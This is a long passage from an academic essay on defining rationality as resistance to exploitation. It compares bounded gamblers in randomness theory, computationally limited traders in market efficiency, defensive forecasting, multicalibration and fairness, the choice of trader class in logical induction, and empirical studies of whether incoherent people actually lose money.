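A sequence like the one in the first row is easy to describe. We list the polynomial-time strategies and give the first one a starting capital of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Their combined capital is always the average of what it would be after a 0 and after a 1, so at least one of those digits doesn't increase it. If we always choose such a digit, the combined capital never exceeds 1, so no strategy on the list can win. A computer can carry out this procedure, with some care over rounding, but not in polynomial time. Anyone with enough time could run the same program and predict every digit. Oesterheld and colleagues use a bounded notion of randomness like this one in their theorem about unpredictable payoffs.

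The class in the third row is the most disputed. A computer can produce better and better lower estimates of these gamblers' capital, but may never be able to determine how close they are. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved around 1970 that the sequences that withstand this class are exactly those that are random by Per Martin-Löf's definition, which didn't mention gambling. But he saw no good reason to allow approximation from below and not from above. He thought the class was too broad and called the sequences that withstand it "hyperrandom". *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) describes one possible reply, which is to find a game with computable strategies that yields the same sequences. The permitted stakes also matter. According to *Integer Valued Betting strategies and Turing Degrees* (2015), requiring gamblers to bet whole numbers of units leads to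 a quite different theory of randomness.

These disagreements are about which definition best captures an intuitive idea or leads to the best mathematics. Nobody thinks a sequence *ought* to be random. Somebody who needs random numbers for a lottery has a practical reason to prefer one notion to another, but that reason comes from the requirements of the lottery. The terms can still cause confusion because, as *Randomness?* (2019) warns, "Schnorr randomness" has two meanings in the literature.

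### Efficient markets

Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect the available information. A more precise definition by Burton Malkiel, quoted in Franzoni's (2026) lecture slides, is that a market is efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to everyone wouldn't change the prices. This implies that nobody can make an economic profit, meaning a profit after all costs, by trading on that information. Michael Jensen had used this condition as the definition in 1978. If it costs 2 to find out that a share will rise by 1 tomorrow, the market can be efficient even though the rise is predictable.

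The usual classification has three levels. As Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* explains, the weak form concerns past prices and other market data, the semi-strong form adds all other public information, and the strong form adds private information. A director who knows about a secret takeover bid may be able to profit in a market that is efficient in the semi-strong sense. One reason to separate the weak and semi-strong forms is that past prices take almost no effort to look up, whereas analysing a company's accounts takes a lot of work.

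Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, instead limit what traders can do with the information by letting them remember only the last m price changes. Each day a strategy predicts a rise or a fall, or abstains. It gains 1 for a correct prediction and loses 1 for an incorrect one. A market is efficient with respect to memory-m strategies if none of them has a positive expected gain.

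For example, suppose a price moves in three-day cycles. Coin tosses decide the first two days, and the third day depends on them.

| First day | Second day | Third day |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up |
| Up | Down | Down |
| Down | Up | Down |
| Down | Down | Up |

A trader who remembers only one day can't profit, because a rise on the second day is followed by a rise half the time and a fall half the time. A trader who remembers two days can predict a rise after two moves in the same direction and a fall after two moves in opposite directions. This strategy is always right on the third day and breaks even on average on the others, so the trader gains 1 per cycle. Hasanhodzic and colleagues use longer versions of this pattern to prove that, for every m, some market is efficient for traders with memory m but not for traders with memory m + 1.

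Unlike Ville's gambler, these traders also change what they are betting on. In the model, a correct prediction makes the price change smaller, and an incorrect one makes it larger. A trader with a short memory can therefore create opportunities for one with a longer memory. In some markets, the trader with the longer memory makes more after the short-memory trader has traded than it could have made in the original market, or after another trader with the same long memory had traded.

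Memory is only one possible limit. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) argues for the claim in its title, using the weak form of efficiency. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that a computer could find solutions to NP-complete problems about as easily as it can check them. A preprint, *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), objects that some earlier work considers only when to enter a trade, although a trader makes no profit until closing it. It claims that working out whether a market will reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, and that markets are efficient in practice because traders would have to process too much data.

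Hasanhodzic and colleagues think it makes no sense to discuss market efficiency without saying what resources the traders have. A market may look efficient to a day trader while a hedge fund with better computers makes money from it. Economists may value informative prices, but they can't sensibly require that no trader be able to beat the market. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that a perfectly efficient market is impossible, because nobody would have an incentive to gather the information that prices are supposed to reflect. Perfect efficiency is mostly a benchmark for real markets.

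### Forecasts that pass tests

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. Foster and Hart (2023) measure this with a calibration score. For each day, they square the difference between the forecast and the frequency of rain on all days with that forecast. The score is the average of these squares over all days, and a perfect score is 0.

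Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who correctly says 100% or 0% each day both score 0. De Finetti's squared penalty does distinguish them, since it is 0.25 a day for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature can predict any deterministic forecaster's forecast, and can defeat the forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise, an example due to the statistician Philip Dawid. But Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the weather. Foster and Hart point out that this makes calibration a doubtful test of expertise, since a forecaster can pass without knowing any meteorology.

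In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer return to gambling. Each day a player called Skeptic announces S(p), the number of bets on rain he will buy at each possible price p. A negative number means he will sell. The forecaster then announces p, and Skeptic gains S(p) × (1 − p) if it rains and loses S(p) × p if it doesn't.

If S is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, the forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from gaining. If S(p) is 0 at some price, she announces that price and Skeptic doesn't bet. For example, if S(p) = 10 × (0.7 − p), she announces 0.7. Otherwise S is either positive at every price, so Skeptic always buys and she announces 1, or negative at every price, so he always sells and she announces 0.

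The continuity condition rules out Dawid's example. Suppose Skeptic buys one bet on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, while Nature makes it rain only when the forecast is below 0.5. Skeptic then gains at least 0.5 every day. If he must switch gradually from buying to selling, he makes no bet at some price near 0.5, and the forecaster can choose that price. The traders in logical induction have to respond continuously to prices for much the same reason.

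The forecaster can also protect herself by tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 after Nature has settled the weather. Skeptic's expected gain is then only 0.01 a day, whether or not it rains. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) shows that the two kinds of protection are closely related, because blurring Skeptic's bets makes them continuous.

Defensive forecasts are only as good as the tests they have to pass. Suppose Skeptic checks only that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can pass by forecasting 100% whenever the number of rainy days so far is at least the sum of her previous forecasts, and 0% otherwise. If dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, she will be certain and wrong every day. But after 100 days, her average forecast is 50% and it has rained on 50% of the days.

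A better Skeptic also checks calibration and uses information such as yesterday's air pressure. Vovk and colleagues took a forecaster built to withstand a calibration test and ran it on 1,000 random digits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. On the random digits, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on past frequencies. They adapted fairly quickly to the zeros, then paused around 0.5 as they rose again during the ones.

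Any test of randomness can play the part of Skeptic. *Predictions as statements and decisions* uses a lemma by Leonid Levin to turn such a test into forecasts that are ideal with respect to that test. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* calls a forecasting strategy "perfect relative to" a given law of probability, which leaves open whether the strategy is good in other respects. People criticize weather forecasters for being badly calibrated, but they rarely regard calibration as more than a minimum standard.

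### Forecasts about people

Suppose a hospital's program gives each of 1,000 patients a 60% chance of surviving for five years, and 600 do, so the program is perfectly calibrated. But 350 of the 500 men survive and only 250 of the 500 women, so it underestimates the men's chances and overestimates the women's.

Multicalibration, which researchers in algorithmic fairness introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each group in a specified collection. Under the definition in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), if the program gives a number v to enough members of any group S in the collection, the average true probability for those members must be within α of v. The hospital's program is off by 0.1 for both sexes, so it fails if α is 0.05.

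Dwork and colleagues connect this to a definition with explicit challengers. A medical board receives a patient's file with an outcome that either really happened or was simulated using the program's probability. The board has a class of yes-or-no tests to apply to the file. The program is outcome-indistinguishable relative to that class if, for every test, the probability of "yes" differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

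One possible test is whether the patient is a woman who survived. The answer is "yes" for 25% of the real files and 30% of the simulated ones, so the test's advantage is 0.05. If the board also sees the program's prediction for each patient, this requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Each group corresponds to a test that is about as hard to compute, and vice versa.

This definition has challengers but no loss. The board doesn't win money, as Skeptic does, and neither answer counts as a success for the program. A test that returns "yes" less often for simulated outcomes than for real ones is just as damaging as one that returns it more often.

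How hard it is to pass depends on what the challengers know. In stronger versions, the board can ask for predictions about any patient or read the program's code. Passing can then require far more computation than running the tests, because a test can use the program's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that, to pass, some programs would need almost as much computation as it takes to find the true probabilities.

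A program can pass and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test in the class can distinguish the two groups. A program that assigns every patient a survival probability of 0.5 passes, although it is off by 0.5 for each of them. This resembles pricing an uncalculated binary digit of π at 0.5.

Research on multicalibration in 2026 has concentrated on how demanding it is. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) calls the challengers auditors and distinguishes two ways of adding up the biases they find. Suppose one auditor finds a bias of 0.05 among forecasts of 60% and none among forecasts of 30%, while another finds none among the first and 0.04 among the second. The ordinary error is the largest total for any single auditor, here 0.05. The "swap" error adds the largest bias that any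 auditor finds for each forecast, here 0.09. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) studies how many examples a program needs to learn from. It constructs groups for which any multicalibrated program would also solve a decoding problem that requires a lot of data.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) studies forecasts made one at a time. In one result, a forecaster combines m copies of a method that ignores the context, such as which patient is next. If there are N equally likely kinds of context, each with its own correct range, her forecasts will be in the correct range at most m/N of the time on average. With 10 copies and 1,000 kinds of context, that is at most 1%.

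### Who chooses the groups?

In all these fields, the definition specifies a class of challengers. A sequence is random relative to some strategies, a market is efficient relative to some information, and a program is multicalibrated relative to some groups. This causes little trouble for randomness and market efficiency, because nobody claims that every sequence or market ought to satisfy one particular version. Different versions suit different purposes, and a theorem about one doesn't contradict a theorem about another.

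Multicalibration is a harder case because the predictions may affect people's lives. Suppose the hospital corrects its program to predict a 70% chance of survival for men and 50% for women. Of the 500 women, 100 have a disability, and only 30 of them survive, compared with 220 of the other 400. The program is multicalibrated for the two sexes but overestimates disabled women's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Whether it passes depends on whether someone included disabled women among the groups to be checked.

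One way to avoid choosing groups by hand is to include every group that a simple enough rule can pick out. Dwork and colleagues give small decision trees as an example of such rules. But a rule can use only what is in the files, so if the hospital doesn't record disabilities, no test will find patients who have them. Dwork and colleagues allow for adding new information later, which gives the challengers new tests, but somebody still has to decide what is worth recording.

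The tolerance also allows larger errors in small groups than in large ones. Disabled women who survived make up 3% of the real files and 5% of the simulated ones, so checking for them gives an advantage of only 0.02. A board with ε set at 0.05 would overlook this, even though the error in these women's chances of survival is 0.2. The usual definition of multicalibration avoids this problem by measuring the error within each group, but it ignores predictions that apply to very few of the group's members, which can leave out up to a fraction α of the group in total. Choosing α is partly a statistical decision, since rare cases provide little data, and partly a decision about how many people the program may misjudge.

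Even when people agree on which groups to consider, they can disagree about whether accuracy is what fairness requires. Suppose two groups repay loans at rates of 70% and 50%. A multicalibrated program will reproduce that difference in its predictions. Somebody who thinks the difference results from past discrimination might want the bank to lend to both groups equally often. Dwork and colleagues distinguish their approach, which the true probabilities always satisfy, from definitions of fairness that the true probabilities can violate. More tests of accuracy can't settle which kind of definition a bank should use.

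The original claim therefore needs qualifying. Stating the class openly keeps moral judgements out of the *definition* of multicalibration, because whether a program is calibrated for given groups is a question of fact, but it doesn't keep them out of a decision to require multicalibration of a hospital or a bank. Dwork and colleagues use their theorems to argue that auditors of risk predictions should at least be able to query the program, which is a recommendation about what challengers ought to know.

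A hospital that calls its program "multicalibrated for men and women" tells its patients which groups it checked. If it calls the program "fair", it makes a moral claim that depends on those groups without mentioning them. "Rational" is closer to "fair", since calling somebody irrational is usually a criticism. Calling an agent "rational" because polynomial-time traders can't exploit it suggests that other agents should pass the same test, while calling it "inexploitable by polynomial-time traders" doesn't criticize agents that fail.

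## What could justify choosing one class of exploiters over another?

Defining rationality as resistance to exploitation requires choosing a class of traders, because no agent can be safe from all of them. A bettor who has already seen the answer to a question can beat anyone who hasn't. Even if the class includes only traders that a computer can run, no agent that itself runs on a computer can withstand them all.

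### Why the class can't include everyone

An agent might price sentences every day, as in logical induction. For each day n, logicians can use a standard technique to write a sentence in arithmetic that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". A trader runs the agent's program to find the price, then buys the sentence if the price is below 0.5 and sells it otherwise.

| Price | The sentence is | The trader | Trader's gain |
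|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | true | buys | 0.70 |
| 0.4999 | true | buys | 0.5001 |
| 0.50 | false | sells | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | false | sells | 0.80 |

The trader gains at least 0.50 per bet, whatever the price. After each bet, it waits for the background process to prove or refute the sentence before betting again. A proof or refutation is sure to come eventually, because the price is the result of a finite, checkable computation. With only one bet open at a time, the trader never has more than 0.50 at risk. After 1,000 settled bets it has gained at least 500, and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the agent.

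Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the same sentence as a reason for requiring traders to respond continuously to prices, as Skeptic must in defensive forecasting. But this requirement doesn't stop a trader that has worked out the price in advance. Its order for the day is "buy one", which counts as continuous because it doesn't depend on the price.

Only the time limit excludes this trader. If a program could compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader could run that program and exploit the inductor, so computing the prices must take longer than that. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes a logical inductor's prices with the help of a list of traders. It runs each trader on the list for a fixed number of steps before it sets the day's prices. A trader on the list that tried to run the algorithm would have to simulate the algorithm running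 that same trader, and so on without end. It would run out of steps, and the algorithm treats an unfinished trader as having placed no order.

Whichever side can compute the other's move wins. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) proves this for a market with one asset. A trader who has the program that generates the prices can buy before every rise and sell before every fall. But for any trader's program, there is also a series of prices that always moves against it. For example, a trader might own one share on the first day, be short one share on the second (gaining if the price falls), and stay out on the third. If the price moves by 10% a day, it can go from 100 to 90, then 99, then 108.9, so the trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing. The two results are compatible because only one side can respond last in any one market.

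BRIAs have the same limitation, since no agent can cover every hypothesis that has as much computing time as the agent itself. A sequence of prices that no program can compute might resist exploitation by every program, but nobody could build a machine to produce it.

### How much the criterion leaves open

Ruling out "everyone" still leaves many possible classes. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because polynomial-time procedures are easy to combine. If one procedure takes n² steps and another takes the square of the length of its input, running the second on the output of the first can take about n⁴ steps, which is polynomial but not quadratic. They write that their method would work just as well with linear-time traders, whose computing time is at most proportional to the day's number, although the resulting prices would lack some of the properties they prove.

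The difference between time limits also depends on how we number the days. According to *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, every logical inductor contains another one that withstands traders with exponential time. To find it, we keep only the prices from days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and renumber day 2^(2^n) as day n. We renumber the dates of the background process's proofs in the same way.

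Suppose a trader who takes 2^(n²) steps on the nth day of this new calendar could exploit these prices. On day 5 it needs 2^25 steps, or about 34 million. But day 5 is day 4,294,967,296 of the original calendar, so a trader on that calendar could wait until then and do the same calculation in far fewer steps than the day's number. Any exponential-time trader eventually needs fewer steps than the original day's number, so if one could exploit the new prices, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original ones. That is impossible because the original prices form a logical inductor.

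So the same spreadsheet of prices can withstand polynomial-time traders if they trade every day, and exponential-time traders if they trade very rarely. The post calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary", but the two tests aren't equivalent. An agent could have sensible prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and wild prices on all the days between. It might pass the exponential-time test if traders act only on those rare days, even though its daily prices never settle down.

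No choice of class constrains prices over a finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a sequence is a logical inductor. A logical inductor with every price set to 0 for the first billion days would still be one, because exploitation requires unlimited gains and a trader can win only a limited amount in finitely many days. Every real reasoner runs for a finite number of days, so its prices can't show which class it would withstand in the long run.

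The criterion can also reject beliefs that seem ideal. A logical inductor's prices converge over time to coherent values, but an agent that started with those values and never changed them would fail the criterion.

To see why, suppose the language includes statements about an endless series of coin tosses that the axioms don't constrain. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, and their prices must add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024. A trader works through every result for one toss, then for two tosses, and so on, one per day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends 1 on the next result. Because the prices never change, it always gets its money back and never risks more than 1. Within 2,046 days it has tried every result for ten tosses, including one where spending 1 bought at least 1,024 bets. Those bets would be worth at least 1,024 if that result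 were true, and for twenty tosses the figure is over a million.

The trader never collects this money, because nobody learns how the coins landed. But logical induction's definition counts any gain that the proofs so far haven't ruled out, so the trader exploits the agent. The trader couldn't do this to a logical inductor, whose prices can move between a purchase and a sale.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books, but this example shows that it is also stricter in one way. The agent with the fixed prices fails even though nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Meanwhile, a bettor could buy both a sentence and its negation for nothing from the agent that sets every price to 0 on day 23, and that agent passes. A tighter time limit wouldn't help the agent with the fixed prices, since the trader only has to work through a list. To let it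 pass, we would have to change what counts as exploitation, for example by ignoring gains that occur only in outcomes with a total probability of zero.

### The strongest class an agent can withstand

We can't avoid an arbitrary choice by using the largest class of exploiters that any agent can withstand, because there is no largest class.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* works for any class of traders that a program can list. It gives each trader a limited budget, scales down their orders, and combines them into one big trader. On day n, it looks for prices at which the big trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ in any outcome, so the big trader's total gain stays below 1. The big trader copies a fixed fraction of each trader's orders, so if any trader on the list could make unlimited gains on a limited budget, the big trader would too. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*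 also uses a combined trader to prove its theorem about an arbitrary class.

Take any such list, and let A₁ be the agent that this method produces. A trader that runs A₁'s program exploits A₁. If we add that trader to the list, the method produces another agent, A₂, which withstands the longer list. But a trader that runs A₂'s program exploits A₂, so we can add that trader too, and so on forever. We could put the traders from all these steps on a single list and build an agent that withstands them all, but that agent would also have a program, and another trader could run it to exploit the agent.

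We could instead assign each agent the class of all traders that fail to exploit it. This selects exactly one class per agent, but every agent then resists exploitation by its own class. Even an agent that prices every sentence at 0.5 forever has such a class, because traders that never trade can't exploit it.

It makes more sense to compare agents that run on the same machine, as Russell and Subramanian do when they look for the best program. But there may still be several strongest classes. Each of two agents might lose to a trader that runs that agent's program but withstand a trader that runs the other's, so neither would withstand every trader that the other does. One might be better at patterns among prime numbers and the other at predicting long computations. The rule is descriptive, because whether one class contains another is a question of fact, but it can't determine which of these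 agents is the better reasoner unless somebody decides which patterns matter more.

### Traders with the agent's own resources

People don't usually call a chess player irrational for losing to a computer. This suggests testing an agent against traders with about the same resources as it has.

The traders and the agent can't have exactly equal resources, because a trader with enough time to run the agent's program can exploit the agent. Even a trader with much less time might succeed, since the agent has to price many sentences and the trader can choose just one. If the agent divides its time equally among 1,000 sentences and works on each separately, a trader needs little more than a thousandth of that time to compute one price. The traders must therefore be weaker than the agent, but the rule doesn't determine how much weaker.

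A BRIA can need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, because its auction adds little. A logical inductor, however, has to beat only traders that use far less computing time than it does. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and don't give a figure for it, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries out prices.

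Traders can also be limited in different resources. Hasanhodzic and colleagues limit their traders' memory, while Garrabrant and colleagues limit computing time. A trader could have less memory than the agent but more time, and comparing the two would require deciding how much memory makes up for a lack of time.

Matching the traders to the agent also makes agents harder to compare. An agent that can barely add would face only traders that can barely add, and it might pass its test while a much better reasoner failed a harder one. Oesterheld and colleagues, who face a similar problem, suggest that the class of hypotheses should generally include every hypothesis the agent is willing to consider, just as a Bayesian learner gives some initial probability to every theory it takes seriously. Under this rule, an agent that refuses to consider new ideas faces an easier test than an open-minded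 one.

On a given machine, "traders with at most half the agent's computing time" describes a single class. The reason for preferring such a class is that it seems unfair to criticize an agent for failing to do something it couldn't have done. But this principle about criticism doesn't explain why the limit should be a half rather than a tenth.

### The traders an agent will meet

We could test an agent against only the traders in its environment, just as a lock only has to resist the burglars who might try it. This rule is descriptive and selects one class of exploiters for each environment.

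But the class changes with the environment. An agent that prices both rain and no rain at 0.60 would be rational in a village where nobody bets and would become irrational when a bookmaker moved in, even though its reasoning hadn't changed. An environment might also contain a trader that could exploit any agent. For example, if a company sells copies of a forecasting program, a customer with a slightly faster computer can run a copy to find out which price the original is about to quote. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a related case in which two AI players know each other's source code.

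The traders an agent meets also depend partly on the agent. A bookmaker has more reason to visit the village after hearing that somebody there prices both rain and no rain at 0.60. Svozil notes that large or well-known trading strategies can change a market, because their orders move the price and other people adapt to them. We therefore can't always list the traders before testing the agent.

Even when the environment is familiar, it can be hard to decide which traders it contains. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) treats a language model's probabilities as prices and measures the most a trader could be sure to make by trading at most one bet in total. The trader can compare the model's answers to the same question in different languages, in different words or with irrelevant text added. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 in French and 0.70 in English. A trader who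 can use both languages buys half a bet at the French price, sells half a bet at the English price, and is sure to gain 0.05. A trader who can use only English might find nothing to exploit. Nobody knows every question people will ask a language model, so the test's designer has to decide which differences in wording to include.

This rule is suitable for estimating how much an agent is likely to lose. It is less suitable for defining rationality, because we normally think a person can reason badly without meeting anyone who exploits it.

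### The class that gives a reasoner good properties

Garrabrant and colleagues support their criterion by pointing to its consequences. On this approach, we should choose a class of traders that gives a reasoner the properties we already wanted it to have.

Proofs that a logical inductor has a certain property usually describe a trader that would profit if the property were missing. For example, we might want a reasoner not to become certain that a sentence is false without a disproof. Consider a trader with 1 to spend that buys one bet on the sentence when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price sinks towards 0, the trader collects an unlimited number of bets for at most 1 in total. As long as nobody disproves the sentence, all those bets might pay out, so the trader exploits the reasoner. A reasoner that this trader can't exploit therefore can't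 let the price sink to 0 without a disproof.

The class therefore has to contain traders like this one. Writing out its orders for day n takes roughly n³ × log n steps, which is too long for a linear-time trader, although a faster trader might achieve the same result. Polynomial time is more than enough, and so is exponential time, since it allows every polynomial-time trader. This rule therefore determines which traders the class must include, but not which it should exclude.

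Some of a logical inductor's properties also depend on the class of traders. It learns to believe any series of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, even if the proofs take much longer to find. If the traders had exponential time, it would learn any series that a program can write down in exponential time. Wanting a reasoner that learns from patterns is not a reason to prefer either version.

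If we tried to make the choice unique by including only the traders used in the proofs, we would be picking one trader for each property on our list. It would then be no surprise that an agent that withstands them all has every property.

The best defence of Garrabrant and colleagues' choice of class is that they designed their algorithm only to be computable and approximately inexploitable, and the ten other properties followed. People had wanted many of these properties for unrelated reasons. The paper traces interest in calibration back to Pascal, and interest in trusting one's own future reasoning to David Hilbert's time, when mathematicians were looking for logical systems that could be used to establish their own reliability. It isn't obvious that preventing traders from making unlimited money should lead a reasoner to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Getting so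 many separately wanted properties from one short definition is evidence that the definition captures something real about good reasoning.

Schnorr proved that one class of gamblers picks out exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences, but he still thought the class was too broad. Agreement between definitions can show that a class is important without showing that it is the right one.

The evidence for logical induction is also somewhat weaker than the number of properties suggests. Coherence and calibration already had well-known connections with betting, so it isn't very surprising that they follow from a betting criterion. The paper lists 17 desirable properties, and the algorithm clearly fails three of them. One of these, proposed by Gaifman, is that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general claim, until it has seen them all, should approach certainty that the claim is true.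 No computable method can meet this condition and also be coherent in the limit, so anyone who starts from the full list has to drop at least one property.

"Logical Induction" also adjusts at least one property to fit its criterion. The statistician Dennis Lindley named "Cromwell's rule" after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken. The rule forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 except for logical falsehoods and truths. The natural version for mathematics would forbid them for any sentence that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor can break that version on a given day, so the paper proves a weaker property: in the long run, the price of a sentence doesn't approach 0 unless it can be disproved, or 1 unless it can be proved. This is a sensible substitute, but it makes the criterion seem to agree more closely with earlier ideas than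 it did.

A critic could accept all ten theorems and still object that they don't show that calibration, coherence or self-trust is *good*. People had already judged these properties to be good. Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't completely clear whether one of the ten, knowing what one knows, is desirable. Their doubt must come from an independent view about good reasoning, because their criterion implies a version of that property.

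A defender of the polynomial-time criterion might answer that many useful definitions begin with earlier judgements. People trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what felt hot or cold, and later used thermometers to correct those feelings. We could likewise adopt the criterion because it agrees with our judgements in clear cases, then rely on it in unclear ones. This is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but here the earlier judgements are about which ways of reasoning are better rather than which things are hotter.

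We can make the selection rule descriptive by replacing "the properties of a good reasoner" with a list of specific properties, such as calibration and coherence in the limit. But if someone doubts that these properties belong on the list, the theorems alone give them no reason to choose the same traders.

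## Are exploitable agents exploited in fact?

Somebody who sees no reason to be inexploitable could still accept the prediction that exploitable agents should change or disappear over time, because they lose money to anyone who notices their weakness. Similarly, a biologist can predict that slow antelopes will become rare where there are lions without believing that antelopes ought to be fast. But the Dutch book theorem shows only that a bettor could exploit these agents. The prediction also requires that somebody does, and that the losses are large enough to matter.

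### Do incoherent people lose money?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for people who had been harmed by their inconsistencies. Their search for money pumps and Dutch books found 107 articles, but none described a trader repeatedly exploiting someone with cyclic preferences.

They found slightly more on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery ticket over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a woman prefers ticket A, which will probably win a small prize, to ticket B, which might win a large one. But she values A at 3 dollars and B at 5. She starts with 2 dollars and buys B for 5, so she owes 3. A trader offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts. The trader then buys A from her for 3 dollars, which leaves her with no ticket and no money.

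Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals led to losses. In one experiment, participants reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first. The rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after nine. In another, only 2 of 54 participants were still reversing their preferences after three rounds. In a third, reversals didn't become less common, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%.

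Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid these losses, so incoherence does little lasting harm. But the same results partly support the prediction, because exploitation did make incoherence rarer, although people learned from their losses rather than being ruined by them. The evidence is mixed on whether reversals decline when no trader exploits them. They became much less common over five rounds in one auction experiment, but didn't decline over six rounds in another experiment with real money.

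Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if "A and B" could be more probable than A alone. An earlier experiment had found similar results with real money. Arkes and colleagues admit that a lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or looked for it, found nothing and been unable to publish.

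Some incoherence may even be useful. Arkes and colleagues describe a model of an animal that must choose where to feed in winter, when it could starve or meet a predator. Over a wide range of energy reserves, its best chance of survival is to prefer option B to A, C to B and A to C. This cycle does not harm the animal because it pays no fee to switch between options.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, how common prostate cancer was and how reliable a blood test for it was, then compared the consistency of each person's answers with their accuracy. The correlation was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. However, the men's beliefs didn't explain whether they had taken the test. Inconsistent beliefs can't do much harm to people who don't act on them, so this study can't show what happens to people who do.

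### How much could a trader take from shoppers?

A supermarket's records can reveal inconsistent preferences without anyone asking shoppers what they prefer.

| | Price of coffee | Price of cereal | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 2 | 4 coffee, 3 cereal | 18 | 17 |
| February | 2 | 3 | 3 coffee, 4 cereal | 18 | 17 |

In January this shopper chooses the first basket although the second is cheaper, and in February she chooses the second although the first is cheaper. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs 17 and sell it to her in the month when she pays 18. The trader would gain 2, or 5.6% of the 36 she spends.

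In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculated how much a trader could have extracted from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households had been inconsistent at least once. On average, the trader could have taken about 6% of the spending involved in an inconsistency, which they put at about $12.80 based on an average monthly food bill of $213.

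That doesn't mean the households were wasting 6% of their food budgets. The median household was inconsistent in only two of the 325 possible pairs of the 26 periods. Even those inconsistencies might not be real, because the calculation used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts, none of the inconsistencies was large enough to rule out consistent preferences at the usual 5% significance level. They acknowledge that their test is lenient.

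Echenique and colleagues also simulated households that divided their spending among products at random. Only three or four out of 494 were inconsistent, compared with 396 of the real households. They take this as a sign that random spending is a poor benchmark for irrationality. It also shows that one can infer little from passing the test, since a household that spends at random is almost immune to this trader.

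The trader in the study is fictional, and supermarkets don't let people resell groceries to other customers. A comment in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online forum thread, lists some reasons why real money pumps are hard to find. The gain from each trade may be too small to be worth the effort, and people may recognise the trick and refuse to continue. A trader who could make $12.80 from a household only a couple of times in two years could probably earn more doing something else.

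### Do markets eliminate mistaken traders?

Markets might remove irrational agents even if nobody targets them individually. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make a profit, whether through skill or luck. A firm can survive without doing as well as possible if it does better than its actual competitors, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones. Milton Friedman went further in 1953 and argued that this kind of natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise their profits. Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors in 1964, arguing that better forecasters would grow richer and so have more influence on prices.

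Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review attempts to prove such claims, including their own 2006 theorem. The theorem assumes complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome. It also assumes that traders are equally patient and that the total amount available to consume stays within fixed limits. Under these conditions, if some traders have correct beliefs, traders whose beliefs stay wrong eventually lose all their wealth.

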